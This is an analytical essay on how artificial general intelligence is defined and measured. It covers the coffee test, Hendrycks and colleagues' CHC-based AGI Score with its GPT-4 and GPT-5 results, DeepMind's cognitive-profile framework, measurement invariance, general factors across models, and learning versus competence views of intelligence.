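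Several robots have done parts of this task. University of Edinburgh's *Informatics PhD student develops an AI powered coffee making robot* (2025) describes a March 2025 study in which a robot made coffee in a busy kitchen. According to The Engineer's *AI robot prepares coffee and adapts to real world challenges*, the robotic arm followed spoken instructions, worked out how to open unfamiliar drawers to find a mug, then mixed the coffee in a set ratio. TechSpot reports that Memo, a wheeled robot from Sunday Robotics, prepared an espresso in a kitchen in Mountain View, California. In January 2026, Figure AI released a demonstration in which its humanoid robot walked around a full-sized kitchen for four minutes, emptying and reloading a dishwasher in 61 actions, according to OODA Loop's *US's Figure AI humanoid robot completes longest fully autonomous task*.

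None of these demonstrations covers the whole test, which begins at a stranger's front door and ends in another room. In *The robot coffee test* (July 2026), the investor Gunz still treated robot coffee-making as an open question.

Passing the coffee test might also mean less than its proposers hoped. At the workshop, the person who suggested it called it a *pons asinorum*, a first hurdle that separates beginners from the rest, but the 2012 article presented it as the equivalent of a Turing test for robots. In both versions, cheating is supposed to be impractical because programming a robot for every kitchen in advance would cost more than teaching it to learn chores in general. But a company that could cheaply record people making coffee in thousands of homes might train a robot that does little else. Goertzel and Wigmore had listed the coffee test among those that some researchers expected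 narrow systems to pass.

In the comments on their post, the researcher Richard Loosemore suggested accepting a pass only from a system with a record of gradually learning the skill. Goertzel replied that a developer could fake the record by programming in the finished skill and revealing it in stages. Testing more chores also makes narrow preparation harder. eWeek's *The Robot Olympics Put Household Chores to the Test* describes how the company Physical Intelligence did this with a set of household tasks.

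Nilsson's employment goal covers physical as well as office work, so no system is likely to meet it while ordinary kitchens remain difficult for robots.

### How the list differs from a psychometric battery

A psychometric battery groups abilities by how people's scores correlate. Adams and colleagues had no scores to analyse and based their list on discussion among experts, and some of its divisions look arbitrary as a result. Sympathy and empathy, for instance, appear under both emotion and modelling self and others, and the group had no data to show whether they belong under one heading, both or a separate one. The list also has no weights, and the 90% rule is the closest it comes to a pass mark.

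A list of competencies can include abilities that factor analysis misses because almost everyone has them, such as finding one's way around a kitchen. It can also grow without a new study of human test-takers. Adams and colleagues named gaps in their own list, including artistic appreciation, negotiation and complex rescue work. But because experts can add an area whenever they think of one, they can't easily say when the list is complete, and a developer whose system falls short can dispute any area on it.

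Google DeepMind returned to the approach in March 2026, announcing a new framework and a public competition to build tests for it (Burnell and Kelly, 2026). The accompanying paper, *Measuring progress toward AGI*, proposes a taxonomy of the human cognitive abilities an AGI should match. It criticises earlier benchmarks, including Hendrycks and co-authors' CHC-based AGI Score, for covering too little of human cognition and lacking robust comparisons with human performance.

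## AGI defined by the Cattell–Horn–Carroll model of human abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) takes its list of abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) model, whereas the 2009 workshop relied on discussion among experts to choose its list. The paper's 33 authors include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, and Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who helped develop the CHC model.

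"A Definition of AGI" defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency" of a well-educated adult. Versatility and proficiency refer to the breadth and depth of abilities, respectively. Because the standard is one person, an AGI need not have the combined knowledge of all well-educated adults. An AI system's AGI Score measures its progress towards this standard from 0% to 100%, where 100% signifies AGI.

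### Why the CHC model

Hendrycks and colleagues start from humans because humans are the only existing example of general intelligence. They consider the CHC model the best-validated account of human intelligence because it draws on more than a century of factor analysis. Since the late 1990s, the designers of almost all major individually administered intelligence tests have followed the model, explicitly or implicitly, so many tests of separate abilities are available.

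Testing each ability separately matters because a system can use a strong ability to make up for a weak one on a broad task. For example, it might answer questions about a long report by keeping the whole text in its context window, but remember nothing of the report the next day. However, the evidence for the CHC model comes from people, and a test that isolates an ability in people may not isolate it in a machine.

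The definition omits physical skills and the sense of touch because Hendrycks and colleagues want to measure the mind, not the quality of its sensors or limbs. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes the full taxonomy as ten primary domains plus six sensory, motor and domain-specific ones, and treats all six as excluded. However, one point of the AGI Score still depends on moving a mouse pointer quickly, though the mouse can be virtual.

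The definition also leaves out specialised job skills. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a narrow product such as the iPhone can generate billions of dollars without being generally intelligent, and they don't present the AGI Score as a direct predictor of automation. Social skills have no separate domain but appear in several others. For instance, recognising emotions in faces counts towards vision, and working out what someone else believes counts towards reasoning.

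### Ten domains at ten points each

Each domain is worth 10% of the total. In the table, a point is one percentage point of the AGI Score.

| Domain | Abilities and points | Sample task |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense 2, science 2, social science 2, history 2, culture 2 | Say whether making a sandwich takes longer than baking bread |
| Reading and writing | Letters and words 1, reading 3, writing 3, English usage 3 | Count the r's in "raspberry" |
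| Mathematics | Arithmetic 2, algebra 2, geometry 2, probability 2, calculus 2 | Find the chance that too many passengers turn up for an overbooked flight |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction 2, induction 4, theory of mind 2, planning 1, adaptation 1 | Judge whether a shopper knows that the crisps in a sealed can are mouldy |
| Working memory | Text 2, sound 2, vision 4, combinations of these 2 | Put the invented words from a short list in alphabetical order |
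| Long-term memory storage | Associations 4, meaning 3, exact wording or layout 3 | Repeat a phone number given two days earlier |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Fluency 6, avoiding hallucinations 4 | List as many uses of a pencil as possible in a minute |
| Visual processing | Perception 4, generation 3, reasoning 2, scanning 1 | Produce a picture of a horse with eight legs |
| Auditory processing | Speech sounds 1, speech recognition 4, voice 3, rhythm 1, musical judgement 1 | Say "glint" without the l |
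| Speed | Ten abilities at 1 each, including reading, writing, arithmetic and reaction time | Draw as many circles as possible with a mouse in 30 seconds |

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe or want. Working memory holds information for immediate use, while long-term storage keeps it after attention has moved on. Long-term retrieval is how quickly and accurately a system can recall what it already knows, so a model that invents facts loses points for retrieval.

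The equal weights reflect uncertainty about which abilities matter most in machines. In people, reasoning on unfamiliar problems strongly predicts performance on other mental tests, which could justify giving it more than 10%. But Hendrycks and colleagues see no guarantee that this holds for AI systems, and they consider other weightings reasonable too.

### How a grader awards the points

Hendrycks and colleagues base the AGI Score on specified tasks with examples, not on a fixed set of questions. They often name an existing benchmark with a pass mark, but they usually treat passing it as necessary but not sufficient. Anyone can grade a system by hand, using the best tests available at the time, and publish an estimate for others to judge. If a developer may have trained a model on a particular test, the grader should rephrase the questions or use similar new ones.

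Specifying tasks makes the score harder to inflate than a score on a published dataset, and graders can replace a test that has become too easy. But two careful graders may give the same system different scores. Some results are also hard for outsiders to repeat exactly because the induction test uses two private sets of Raven's matrices. Aguilera Briones notes that the CHC model fixes the list of domains but leaves proponents to decide how to adapt the tests, weight the domains and treat memory.

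The pass marks correspond to different levels of human ability. For speed, a system has to match the average well-educated adult. For induction, full marks require the 90th percentile on Raven's matrices, both as pictures and as verbal descriptions, while a system between the 50th and 90th percentiles gets half marks. Mathematics goes up to competition algebra and multivariable calculus. In science, a system that fails chemistry can still get both points, because it needs the top mark in only two of three school subjects.

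Hendrycks and colleagues say that 100% represents a "highly proficient" educated person who has mastered all the tested areas, and that a college degree is not enough. Their one-sentence definition of AGI seems to describe a history graduate who never learned calculus and scores at the median on Raven's matrices, but she could not score 100% on the full battery. She would lose two points for calculus and two for induction. Unless she could use software to make short videos, she would lose another for visual generation, leaving her with at most 95%.

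### The scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5

Hendrycks and colleagues graded two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
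| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

In the first version of the paper, Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 a total of 58%, and some later work repeats that figure. Their summary table listed 5% for working memory, but their detailed table gave 2% for text, 0% for sound, 1% for vision and 1% for combinations, which add up to 4%. The current version corrects the total.

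GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4. Mathematics and reasoning accounted for 13 of those points, and vision and hearing for another 10. The version of GPT-4 tested scored zero on vision and hearing because it could not process images or sound, so a third of the improvement reflects new kinds of input and output as much as better thinking.

Many of GPT-5's 43 missing points also involve images or audio. It lost 16 points across vision, hearing and working memory, and another seven for speed. It read, wrote and calculated quickly but was slow with images and audio. Time spent "thinking" counts against a system in the speed tests, so a model that reasons at length before answering a trivial question can fail them.

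GPT-5 got none of the four points for avoiding hallucinations. To earn them, a model must have a hallucination rate below 5% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, without using a search engine. One of the paper's example questions is about Napoleon's key strategy in his South African campaign, and the correct answer is that there was no such campaign.

### Long-term memory storage

Both models scored zero for storing new information, which Hendrycks and colleagues consider perhaps the most significant obstacle to AGI. They compare this to amnesia, because users have to give the model the context again in every interaction.

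To earn these points, a system must remember information from an earlier session. The examples use delays of 48 hours' or a week's "worth of experiences", with external tools such as internet search switched off. Four points are for remembering associations, such as matching faces or voices to names, applying a user's preference for the Oxford comma without a reminder, or using a cipher learned earlier. Three are for remembering meaning, such as the plot of a film or a 3,000-word story, or what the user discussed a week ago.

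The last three points are for exact recall. In one test, the system sees 10 to 20 words and must later recall at least 90% of them, and at least 90% of the words it gives must be right. With 20 words, it could forget two, add two that weren't on the list, and still pass.

Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortions" for ways of compensating for a weak ability with a strong one. Their main example is the long context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. A programmer can load an entire codebase into it, and the model then responds as if it had learned the project. But the model must reprocess the material, which takes a lot of computation, and too much material can overload its attention. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the method fails when a task requires days or weeks of accumulated experience.

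"A Definition of AGI" also counts search as a workaround for weak memory. A system that looks facts up before answering will make fewer errors, but the paper argues that this hides two weaknesses. The model can't reliably recall what it learned in training, and it has no memory of its own experiences that grows over time. A search tool can retrieve private documents, but the paper does not consider that a substitute for learning from experience. It warns that people who mistake such workarounds for general ability will misjudge when AGI will arrive.

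The argument about cost and scale is convincing for tasks where the workaround fails, but weaker where it succeeds, since a person who relies on a diary can still be a competent adult. Legg and Hutter would count only success, however the system achieved it.

The test rules also leave unclear how to score an assistant that saves notes about each conversation and reads them at the start of the next one. A grader who treats the notes as an external tool would give it no points for storage, but one who treats them as part of the system could give it about six of the ten points, for preferences, procedures, stories, past conversations, short sequences and lists. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a proper memory might continually adjust the model's weights, which supports the stricter reading, but they don't require that design.

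### Scores for 2026 models

The AGI Scores of 27% and 57% are for GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025), and no comparable score for a 2026 model seems to exist. In August 2026, the website that Hendrycks and colleagues maintain for the definition still listed only those two models. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, from November 2026, still uses the scores from their original table. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes another way to combine the domain scores. It also includes some newer models, but it rates them on a different set of 17 benchmarks, so those results are not AGI Scores.

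In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that a score of 100% was unlikely in the next year. Nothing published by late 2026 contradicts them, but nobody has graded a 2026 model, so the prediction has not been checked directly. OpenAI used other evidence to argue that GPT-6 Astra marks the start of the AGI era. Live Science mentions the model's ARC-AGI-3 score and demonstrations in areas such as circuit-board design and legal work.

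A perfect ARC-AGI-3 score would be little evidence of a high total score. Hendrycks and colleagues relate ARC-AGI-3 to adaptation, which is worth one of 100 points, and the original ARC puzzles to induction, which is worth four. They test adaptation itself with a card-sorting task in which the rule changes without warning. GPT-5 missed two points for induction and one for adaptation, so full marks on both would have raised its score from 57% to 60%.

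Some indirect evidence suggests that Astra would fall short. Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?* reports that two analysts at the research firm Forrester classified Astra as an early form of AGI but acknowledged that the learning they saw was confined to a single session. If so, Astra would earn few or none of the storage points, and its score could not be much above 90% even with full marks elsewhere. Diario TI also describes the AGI Society's review of Astra, which found no comparable tests for some abilities. Astra may still have those abilities, but the points for them remain unassigned.

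ZDNet Korea's *범용 인공지능, 2028년에 온다* reports that the researchers thought only long-term storage needed a research breakthrough, and expected ordinary research and engineering to close the other 2025 gaps. They noted that the startup Sesame AI was already ahead of the leading companies on audio, and that Anthropic's Claude models hallucinated less. Adam Khoja, a co-author, estimated a 50% chance that a model would score at least 95% by the end of 2028, and 80% by the end of 2030. Such a model would need at least half of the storage points, because full marks in the other nine domains add up to only 90%.

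### Google DeepMind's cognitive profiles

*Measuring progress toward AGI*, a framework Google DeepMind published in March 2026, also measures machines against a list of human abilities, but it reports no total score. Shane Legg, who had devised universal intelligence with Hutter, co-wrote it. The paper draws its ten "faculties" from psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science more broadly, without adopting the CHC model.

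| Faculty | Example |
|---|---|
| Perception | Understanding what happens in a video |
| Generation | Speaking clearly, or controlling a computer or a robot's body |
| Attention | Ignoring distractions |
| Learning | Picking up a skill by watching someone |
| Memory | Remembering to buy milk on reaching the shop |
| Reasoning | Drawing a valid conclusion |
| Metacognition | Monitoring one's own thinking |
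| Executive functions | Planning, or switching to another way of thinking |
| Problem solving | Finding a solution in a particular subject |
| Social cognition | Responding appropriately to other people |

Problem solving and social cognition combine several of the other faculties. Burnell and his co-authors hypothesize that a system with a significant weakness in any of the ten faculties will probably fail at some real-world tasks that most people can do.

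The two lists overlap only partly. Attention, metacognition and social cognition are separate faculties in DeepMind's framework but not separate domains in the AGI Score. General knowledge is a domain in the AGI Score but only a part of memory in DeepMind's framework. Speed is worth 10% of the AGI Score, but DeepMind's framework does not count it as a faculty because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. Burnell and his co-authors would instead measure speed across all the faculties.

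Their human baseline is more explicit than that of Hendrycks and colleagues. They propose giving the same tasks to a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, equivalent to an American high-school diploma. People and machines would get the same instructions, response formats and access to tools. The tasks should be private, and an independent third party should check the tasks and the results. Hendrycks and colleagues give human comparison levels for many individual tasks but no total for any person, so readers can't tell how far a typical graduate would be from 100%.

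For each faculty, a grader would calculate the percentage of people in the sample that the system outperforms. The result is a profile, perhaps the 95th percentile for memory but the 30th for social cognition, with an estimate of the uncertainty in each figure. The profile avoids a problem that Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge in their total score, where a system with no long-term storage could score 90% despite being severely impaired. They recommend publishing the domain scores alongside the total.

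Few people would score above the human median in all ten faculties. If the ten scores were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would. Abilities tend to correlate, which raises the share. It would be about one in eleven if every pair correlated at 0.5 and the scores followed bell curves. A system that barely passed the median in every faculty would therefore be above the median in more faculties than most people in the sample.

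The frameworks also treat memory differently. Burnell et al. would measure how well a system keeps track of information over time, regardless of how it stores it. They would test the complete system, including its built-in tools, because companies often don't disclose how the parts work and people use the whole product. An assistant with saved notes could therefore do well, although the people in the baseline would then be allowed notes too. Burnell et al. acknowledge that tools can spoil a test, as when a system searches the internet for a historical event and the test measures its ability to search instead of its memory. They leave such cases to be decided test by test.

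DeepMind's framework has no agreed threshold for AGI. Burnell and his co-authors say that a system below the human median in any of the ten faculties has a significant weakness, but they would want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions even from a system at the 99th percentile in all of them. The paper plots profiles of three hypothetical systems instead of real ones, because existing tests leave large gaps in learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition, and many of the good tests are public, so models may have trained on them.

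## Whether human ability tests measure the same thing in machines

In a digit-span test, an examiner reads out longer and longer lists of digits, and the test-taker repeats each one until they fail. Most adults fail at around seven digits. Psychologists use the result to measure how much a person can hold in mind. A language model can take the same test, but the digits stay in its input while it answers, so the task is closer to copying than to remembering. The AGI Score adapts many human tests to machines, and a machine's result means the same thing as a person's only if the test measures the same ability in both.

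Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBattery*, gave 54 open-weight language models (models anyone can download) text versions of digit span and 12 other psychological tasks. They compared the results with published data from people. The digit-span figures show how often each group got the whole list right:

| Task | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat nine digits in order | 32.7% | 75.0% |
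| Repeat three digits in reverse | 96.1% | 61.1% |

Limited memory can't explain the models' results, because a system that can hold nine digits can also hold three. The models had the three digits in their input and still often failed to reverse them. Hou and colleagues therefore don't treat the scores as estimates of memory capacity.

### Measurement invariance

A test is valid for some purpose if evidence supports the way people interpret its scores. Comparing two groups also requires measurement invariance, which means that the test relates scores to ability in the same way in both groups. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, use a definition that Meredith published in 1993:

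F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ),

where X is the score, ξ is the ability, g is the group and F is the distribution of scores. Once someone's ability is known, in other words, learning which group they belong to doesn't change the prediction of their score.

A test score can be modeled simply as X = α + λξ + noise, where X is the score, ξ is the ability, α is the expected score when ability is zero, and λ is how much the score rises with each unit of ability. Suppose that for people α and λ are both 1, so someone with a memory capacity of 6 repeats about 7 digits. Suppose also that for a language model α is 100 and λ is 0, because it can copy any list of up to 100 digits whatever its capacity. Applying the human equation to the language model's score would give a capacity of 99, although the score contains no information about its capacity.

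Psychometricians also use a weaker condition, in which λ must match but α may differ. This is enough to compare differences within each group, but not to compare a member of one group with a member of the other. The AGI Score compares machines with a well-educated adult, so it would need the stronger condition to show how much of each human ability a machine has.

### The missing premise

The argument from human tests to machine abilities usually has two stated premises and a conclusion:

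1. Studies of people show that a test measures a certain ability.
2. A machine scores well on the test.
3. Therefore, the machine has a high level of that ability.

The conclusion follows only if we also assume that scores on the test depend on the ability in machines as they do in people. Sühr and colleagues compare the mistake of drawing it without this assumption to strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but a reading of zero wouldn't mean the robot was dead. Hernández-Orallo observed in 2016 that AI systems often solve tasks that require intelligence in people without having that intelligence themselves, and he considered this one reason for the field's success.

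Some recent results suggest that particular tests do not measure the same thing in machines as in people. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) tested ten models on a version of Raven's matrices in pictures and another in symbols. People averaged 81% on the pictures but only 43–44% on the symbols, whereas the models did better on text than on images. The format could therefore determine whether people or machines appear to have more fluid ability.

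The same researchers used a memory test in which the player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and must avoid boxes that can no longer contain one. Eleven people scored 0.90 out of 1 from memory and 0.98 with a record of their earlier moves. Several models scored close to zero on the hard picture version even with the full record. Haznitrama and colleagues conclude that people have trouble remembering the information, while models have trouble using it. But GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the images came with a text description, so it may have misread the pictures. Either way, a low score has a different cause in a model than in a person. Of the ten models, only GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had difficulty in roughly the same conditions as people.

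Testing for invariance properly would require a representative sample of machines, and it isn't clear what would count as one. Sühr and colleagues point out that a public leaderboard listed about 4,500 models, many of them derived from a few originals. Their worked example is a personality test. Ability tests, unlike personality tests, have right answers, so a high score at least shows that the machine can solve those items. It's uncertain whether the result extends to anything else. Olawale Salaudeen, one of Sühr's co-authors, also co-wrote "A Definition of AGI".

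That definition has a similar difficulty with working memory. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4 full marks for holding text in working memory, the same as GPT-5, but in the section on reading they partly attribute GPT-4's trouble with long documents and proofreading to its "imprecise working memory". A person with that score would not be expected to have such trouble.

### Disputes about the human model

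Psychologists also disagree about how well the CHC model describes people. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two 2019 papers on its limitations, one by Wasserman and one by Canivez and Youngstrom. Canivez and Youngstrom argue that g accounts for most of what intelligence tests reliably measure, and that the broad abilities, on which the AGI Score bases its domains, add little.

If a test has a loading of 0.8 on g and 0.3 on a broad ability that is independent of g, then g accounts for 64% of the variation in its scores and the broad ability for 9%. A separate score for the broad ability would therefore mostly measure g.

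If this criticism is right, the evidence for dividing human intelligence into ten or so parts is weaker than the evidence for g, which the AGI Score doesn't use. Separate scores could still be more useful for machines, which can be very strong in one ability and very weak in another, as people rarely are. GPT-5, for example, scored 100% in mathematics and 0% in long-term storage. But the case for separate scores would then rest on how machines perform rather than on a century of factor analysis on people.

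Researchers also disagree about where g comes from. In 2006, Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed that abilities reinforce one another as a child develops, a theory known as mutualism. For example, a child with a large vocabulary learns more from an explanation of fractions, and practice with fractions may in turn improve reasoning. After years of this, children who are good at one thing tend to be good at others, even if no single ability causes the pattern. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) lists mutualism among the theories in which g is a statistical summary but not a cause.

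If mutualism is correct, the correlations among human abilities result from how people develop, and a machine trained differently need not share them. A short test can indicate many untested abilities in people because those abilities are correlated, but researchers would have to establish separately that the same correlations hold in machines.

### Whether machine scores have a general factor

Researchers have looked for a general factor in machines by treating models as the test-takers and benchmarks as the tests. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) describes this analogy as mathematical rather than cognitive. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) recounts two early studies, by Burnell and co-authors in 2023 and by Ilić and Gignac in 2024. The table compares them with three from 2026:

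| Study | Models | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and co-authors | 29 | Tasks from the HELM benchmark | Three factors, the largest with 33% of the shared variance |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 benchmarks | One factor with 66% of the variance |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 benchmarks | One factor with 75% of the variance |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 benchmarks | First component with 90% of the variance |
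| Hou and colleagues | 54 | 13 psychological tasks | Two shared dimensions |

The percentages aren't strictly comparable. Burnell and co-authors report a share of the variance that the tests have in common. Krakauer used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that captures as much of the total variance as possible, including variance specific to one test. Still, three of the five studies found a single dominant dimension that accounted for at least 66% of the variance, while Krakauer puts the usual figure for people at 40–60%.

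A large general factor can appear even when abilities are uncorrelated among models of the same size. Suppose four small models score (20, 20), (20, 30), (30, 20) and (30, 30) on two benchmarks, and four large models score exactly 40 points higher on both. Within each group, the correlation between the benchmarks is zero. Across all eight models, the difference in size alone raises the correlation to 0.94, and the first principal component accounts for 97% of the variance.

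There is evidence that something like this happens with real models. In Burnell and co-authors' study, the largest factor had a correlation of 0.70 with the logarithm of the number of parameters, and Hou and colleagues found that their first dimension was closely related to scale. Krakauer adds other explanations: models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, companies optimise for known benchmarks, and developers design each model to improve on its predecessors. Human test-takers are not designed to improve on earlier test-takers in this way.

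Comparing only models from the same period reduces the effect of steady improvement. Krakauer did this with four benchmarks. The first component's share was 92% for models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% for those from the next six months, and 64% for those released after reasoning models arrived in September 2024. He interprets the fall as growing specialisation, but the groups contained eight, seven and four models, and he acknowledges that four are too few to confirm a second factor.

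The factor can still be real even if scale explains much of it. Larger models trained on more data may well have greater general ability, and a forecaster could use the factor to predict scores on a new benchmark. But that ability would come from scale, and Sühr and colleagues warn that calling it intelligence leads people to expect everything that accompanies intelligence in humans. Ilić and Gignac themselves preferred to call it achievement.

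Whether machine abilities fall into the same groups as human ones bears more directly on the AGI Score. Hou and colleagues sorted their 13 tasks into five groups, such as working memory and cognitive control. They tried to predict each model family's score on a task from its other scores, and checked whether giving extra weight to tasks in the same group helped. It helped no more reliably than random groupings did, based on a comparison with all 600,600 ways of dividing the tasks into groups of the same sizes. This counts against applying human categories to machines, though the groups weren't the CHC abilities and the largest model tested had 141 billion parameters. No group of people has taken all 13 tasks, so nobody knows whether the categories would predict human scores any better.

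### Combining the domain scores

Even if each domain score were valid, the overall score would still depend on the method used to combine them. As percentages of full marks, GPT-5's ten scores are 90, 100, 100, 70, 40, 0, 40, 40, 60 and 30. Their arithmetic mean is 57, but their geometric mean, the tenth root of their product, is 0 because one of the scores is 0.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, which Fares Fourati published in October 2025, takes a middle course by using a whole family of means:

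M_p = (average of s_i^p)^(1/p),

where s_i is the score in domain i. With p at 1, this is the arithmetic mean. As p falls, low scores count for more, with the geometric mean at p = 0 and the harmonic mean at p = −1. For two scores of 100 and 25, these three means are 62.5, 50 and 40. Fourati averages M_p over all values of p from −1 to 1, which gives GPT-4 7% and GPT-5 24%. He used GPT-5's original working-memory score of 50, and the corrected score of 40 lowers the result to about 23%.

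A negative power of zero is undefined, so Fourati replaces zero scores in this formula with a floor of one millionth, which he describes as a minimal detectable competence. His table then gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%, although his text says it falls to near zero. The 16% implies a floor of one millionth of full marks, or 0.0001%.

The floor matters because the coherence score is extremely sensitive to ability scores near zero. If GPT-5 had scored 1% in long-term storage instead of 0%, its AGI Score would have risen from 57% to 57.1%, but its coherence score would have risen from about 23% to about 36%. No grader could measure memory precisely enough for a one-point difference to justify a 13-point change in coherence.

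The result also depends on how the domains are divided. Older versions of the CHC model treated long-term storage and retrieval as a single ability. Merging the two and giving GPT-5 the average of its scores on them, 20%, leaves nine domains and raises the geometric mean from 0% to 54%. The arithmetic mean rises only from 57% to 61%.

Fourati cites GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2 as support for his measure. GPT-5 scored about 10% or 18%, depending on the version, which is closer to 24% than to 57%. This is weak evidence because the two scales have no common unit. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 had scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2, but that score doesn't show that its abilities had become balanced.

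The argument for penalising low scores is that abilities work together, so strength in one may not make up for weakness in another. An assistant that reasons well but forgets every instruction overnight will fail at any job that requires both reasoning and memory, and better reasoning won't help. In people, limited working memory can hold back reasoning and learning. Hernández-Orallo notes that scoring a system by its worst result also prevents it from making up for failures on difficult problems with successes on many easy ones.

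One argument for equal weights and a simple average is that nobody knows which abilities matter most in machines. Weighting domains equally is at least more deliberate than averaging over questions. Sühr and colleagues give the example of MMLU, a widely used knowledge test with 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. Averaging over all its questions gives law almost six times the weight of chemistry. A simple average across domains also rises when any domain improves, whereas a strict weakest-link score rises only when the worst domain does.

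A weakest-link rule can also give people badly misleading scores. Someone who has been deaf from birth and communicates in sign language might score zero in auditory processing. An arithmetic mean would lower their general intelligence score by up to ten points, but a geometric mean would reduce it to zero. The rule makes sense for tasks that need all the abilities at once, but many tasks don't. An average with the domain scores printed beside it seems the better summary, because readers can see the zero and judge whether it matters for their task.

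### The battery as a checklist

Defenders of the AGI Score can avoid much of the dispute over invariance by claiming only that the battery is a checklist of things well-educated adults can do. A machine that can do them all matches those adults across the list, however it works internally, just as a calculator really does add. Factor studies of humans then serve only to make the list broad, and machine scores don't need to have the same structure as human scores. The paper partly supports this reading, since Hendrycks and colleagues describe their definition as a collection of well-specified tasks rather than a dataset.

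The reply works well for tasks that are valuable in themselves, such as transcribing speech, writing a clear paragraph or solving an equation. It works less well for digit lists and Raven's matrices, because hardly anyone needs a machine to repeat nine digits or complete a pattern of shapes. Psychologists included such tasks because they indicate something about a person's other abilities. If a checklist makes no claim about those other abilities, there is little reason to include these tasks.

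Hendrycks and colleagues also claim more than a checklist can support. They want to know whether AI systems "possess the underlying CHC narrow abilities that humans have", which requires evidence that each test isolates the same ability in a machine as in a person. Without that evidence, a score of 100% would show that a system could do everything on the list, but users would still have to test it on the work they want done.

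## Learning ability or acquired competence

People have to learn arithmetic before they can do it. Because competence and the ability to learn usually go together in people, it rarely matters which one is called intelligence. Machines can have one without the other. A pocket calculator, for example, can do arithmetic without having learned anything. Definitions of AGI differ over which is required.

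On the learning view, a system is generally intelligent if it can learn what it doesn't yet know. The psychologist Herbert Woodrow, whom Legg and Hutter quote, defined intelligence as "the capacity to acquire capacity". On the competence view, a system only needs to be able to do what people do already, however it acquired the ability. Chollet cites Marvin Minsky's 1968 definition of AI as an example, because it mentions only performing "tasks that would require intelligence if done by humans".

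In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Pei Wang (2019) gives a strict version of the learning view. He defines intelligence as an information-processing system's capacity to "adapt to its environment while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources". A system has insufficient knowledge when it has no perfect procedure for a problem, and insufficient resources when it lacks the time or memory to run one. The system must also be finite, work in real time and accept tasks of any content.

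Wang defines adaptation as a system's use of past experience to deal with the future within its own lifetime. An attempt to do this counts as adaptation whatever its result, so a system that draws a sensible lesson from its past has adapted even if the world then changes and the lesson does harm. Wang describes the opposite of intelligence as "having a constant and invariant ability", as an instinct or an ordinary program does.

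| Definition | What counts | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Wang | Adapting with too little knowledge and time | Learning |
| Chollet | Skill gained per unit of priors and experience | Learning |
| Goldfeder and colleagues | Speed of acquiring useful skills | Learning |
| Legg and Hutter | Reward in environments the agent doesn't know in advance | Results that require learning |
| The 2009 roadmap | Learning, and being taught, to do most paid jobs | Both |
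| The AGI Score and DeepMind's profiles | Ten kinds of human ability, including some learning | Mostly competence |
| Hernández-Orallo and colleagues' generality | Even success up to a level of difficulty | Competence |
| OpenAI's charter | Outperforming people at most valuable work | Competence |

Legg and Hutter's definition is hard to classify as a measure of learning ability or of acquired competence because it scores only results. An agent with the right behaviour built in does as well as one that learns it. But two environments can look the same at first and then reward opposite actions, so an agent that does well in most environments has to find out which one it is in.

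### Hard cases

On the competence view, an experienced tax lawyer is generally intelligent and a bright six-year-old isn't yet, but on the learning view the child might be the more intelligent one. Legg and Hutter consider this a question of time scale. They argue that solving a hard problem immediately shows experience, while solving it eventually may show only persistence, since trying a vast number of solutions can work in the end. They define intelligence as learning as quickly as the problem allows.

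Knowledge makes further learning faster, so defining intelligence as learning ability doesn't clearly favour the child. The lawyer could learn in an hour a new tax rule that the child couldn't learn in a year. The child scores higher only on a measure that discounts what the lawyer already knows, as Chollet's does.

Ned Block's enormous table of ready-made replies is a problem for the competence view. In the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Tim Maudlin argues that only the people who programmed such a table would be intelligent. A table with an entry for every possible conversation would also pass a behavioural test of learning, although the learning view seems to exclude it because nothing in it changes. Its entries would include conversations in which a user teaches it a new card game, and it would then produce good moves.

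Excluding the table requires looking at how it works. Chollet would count its contents as priors. *A General Theory of Intelligence* states that, in Wang's framework, a system with sufficient knowledge and resources does not need to adapt.

Nobody could build the lookup table, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^400 possible sequences of 100 words, and the observable universe contains only roughly 10^80 atoms. Maudlin replies that size is irrelevant to a conceptual point, and he is right that the example defeats a purely behavioural definition. But size matters when behaviour is used as evidence. A real system that copes with questions nobody has asked before can't have stored all the answers, so wide competence on new questions indicates something more than storage.

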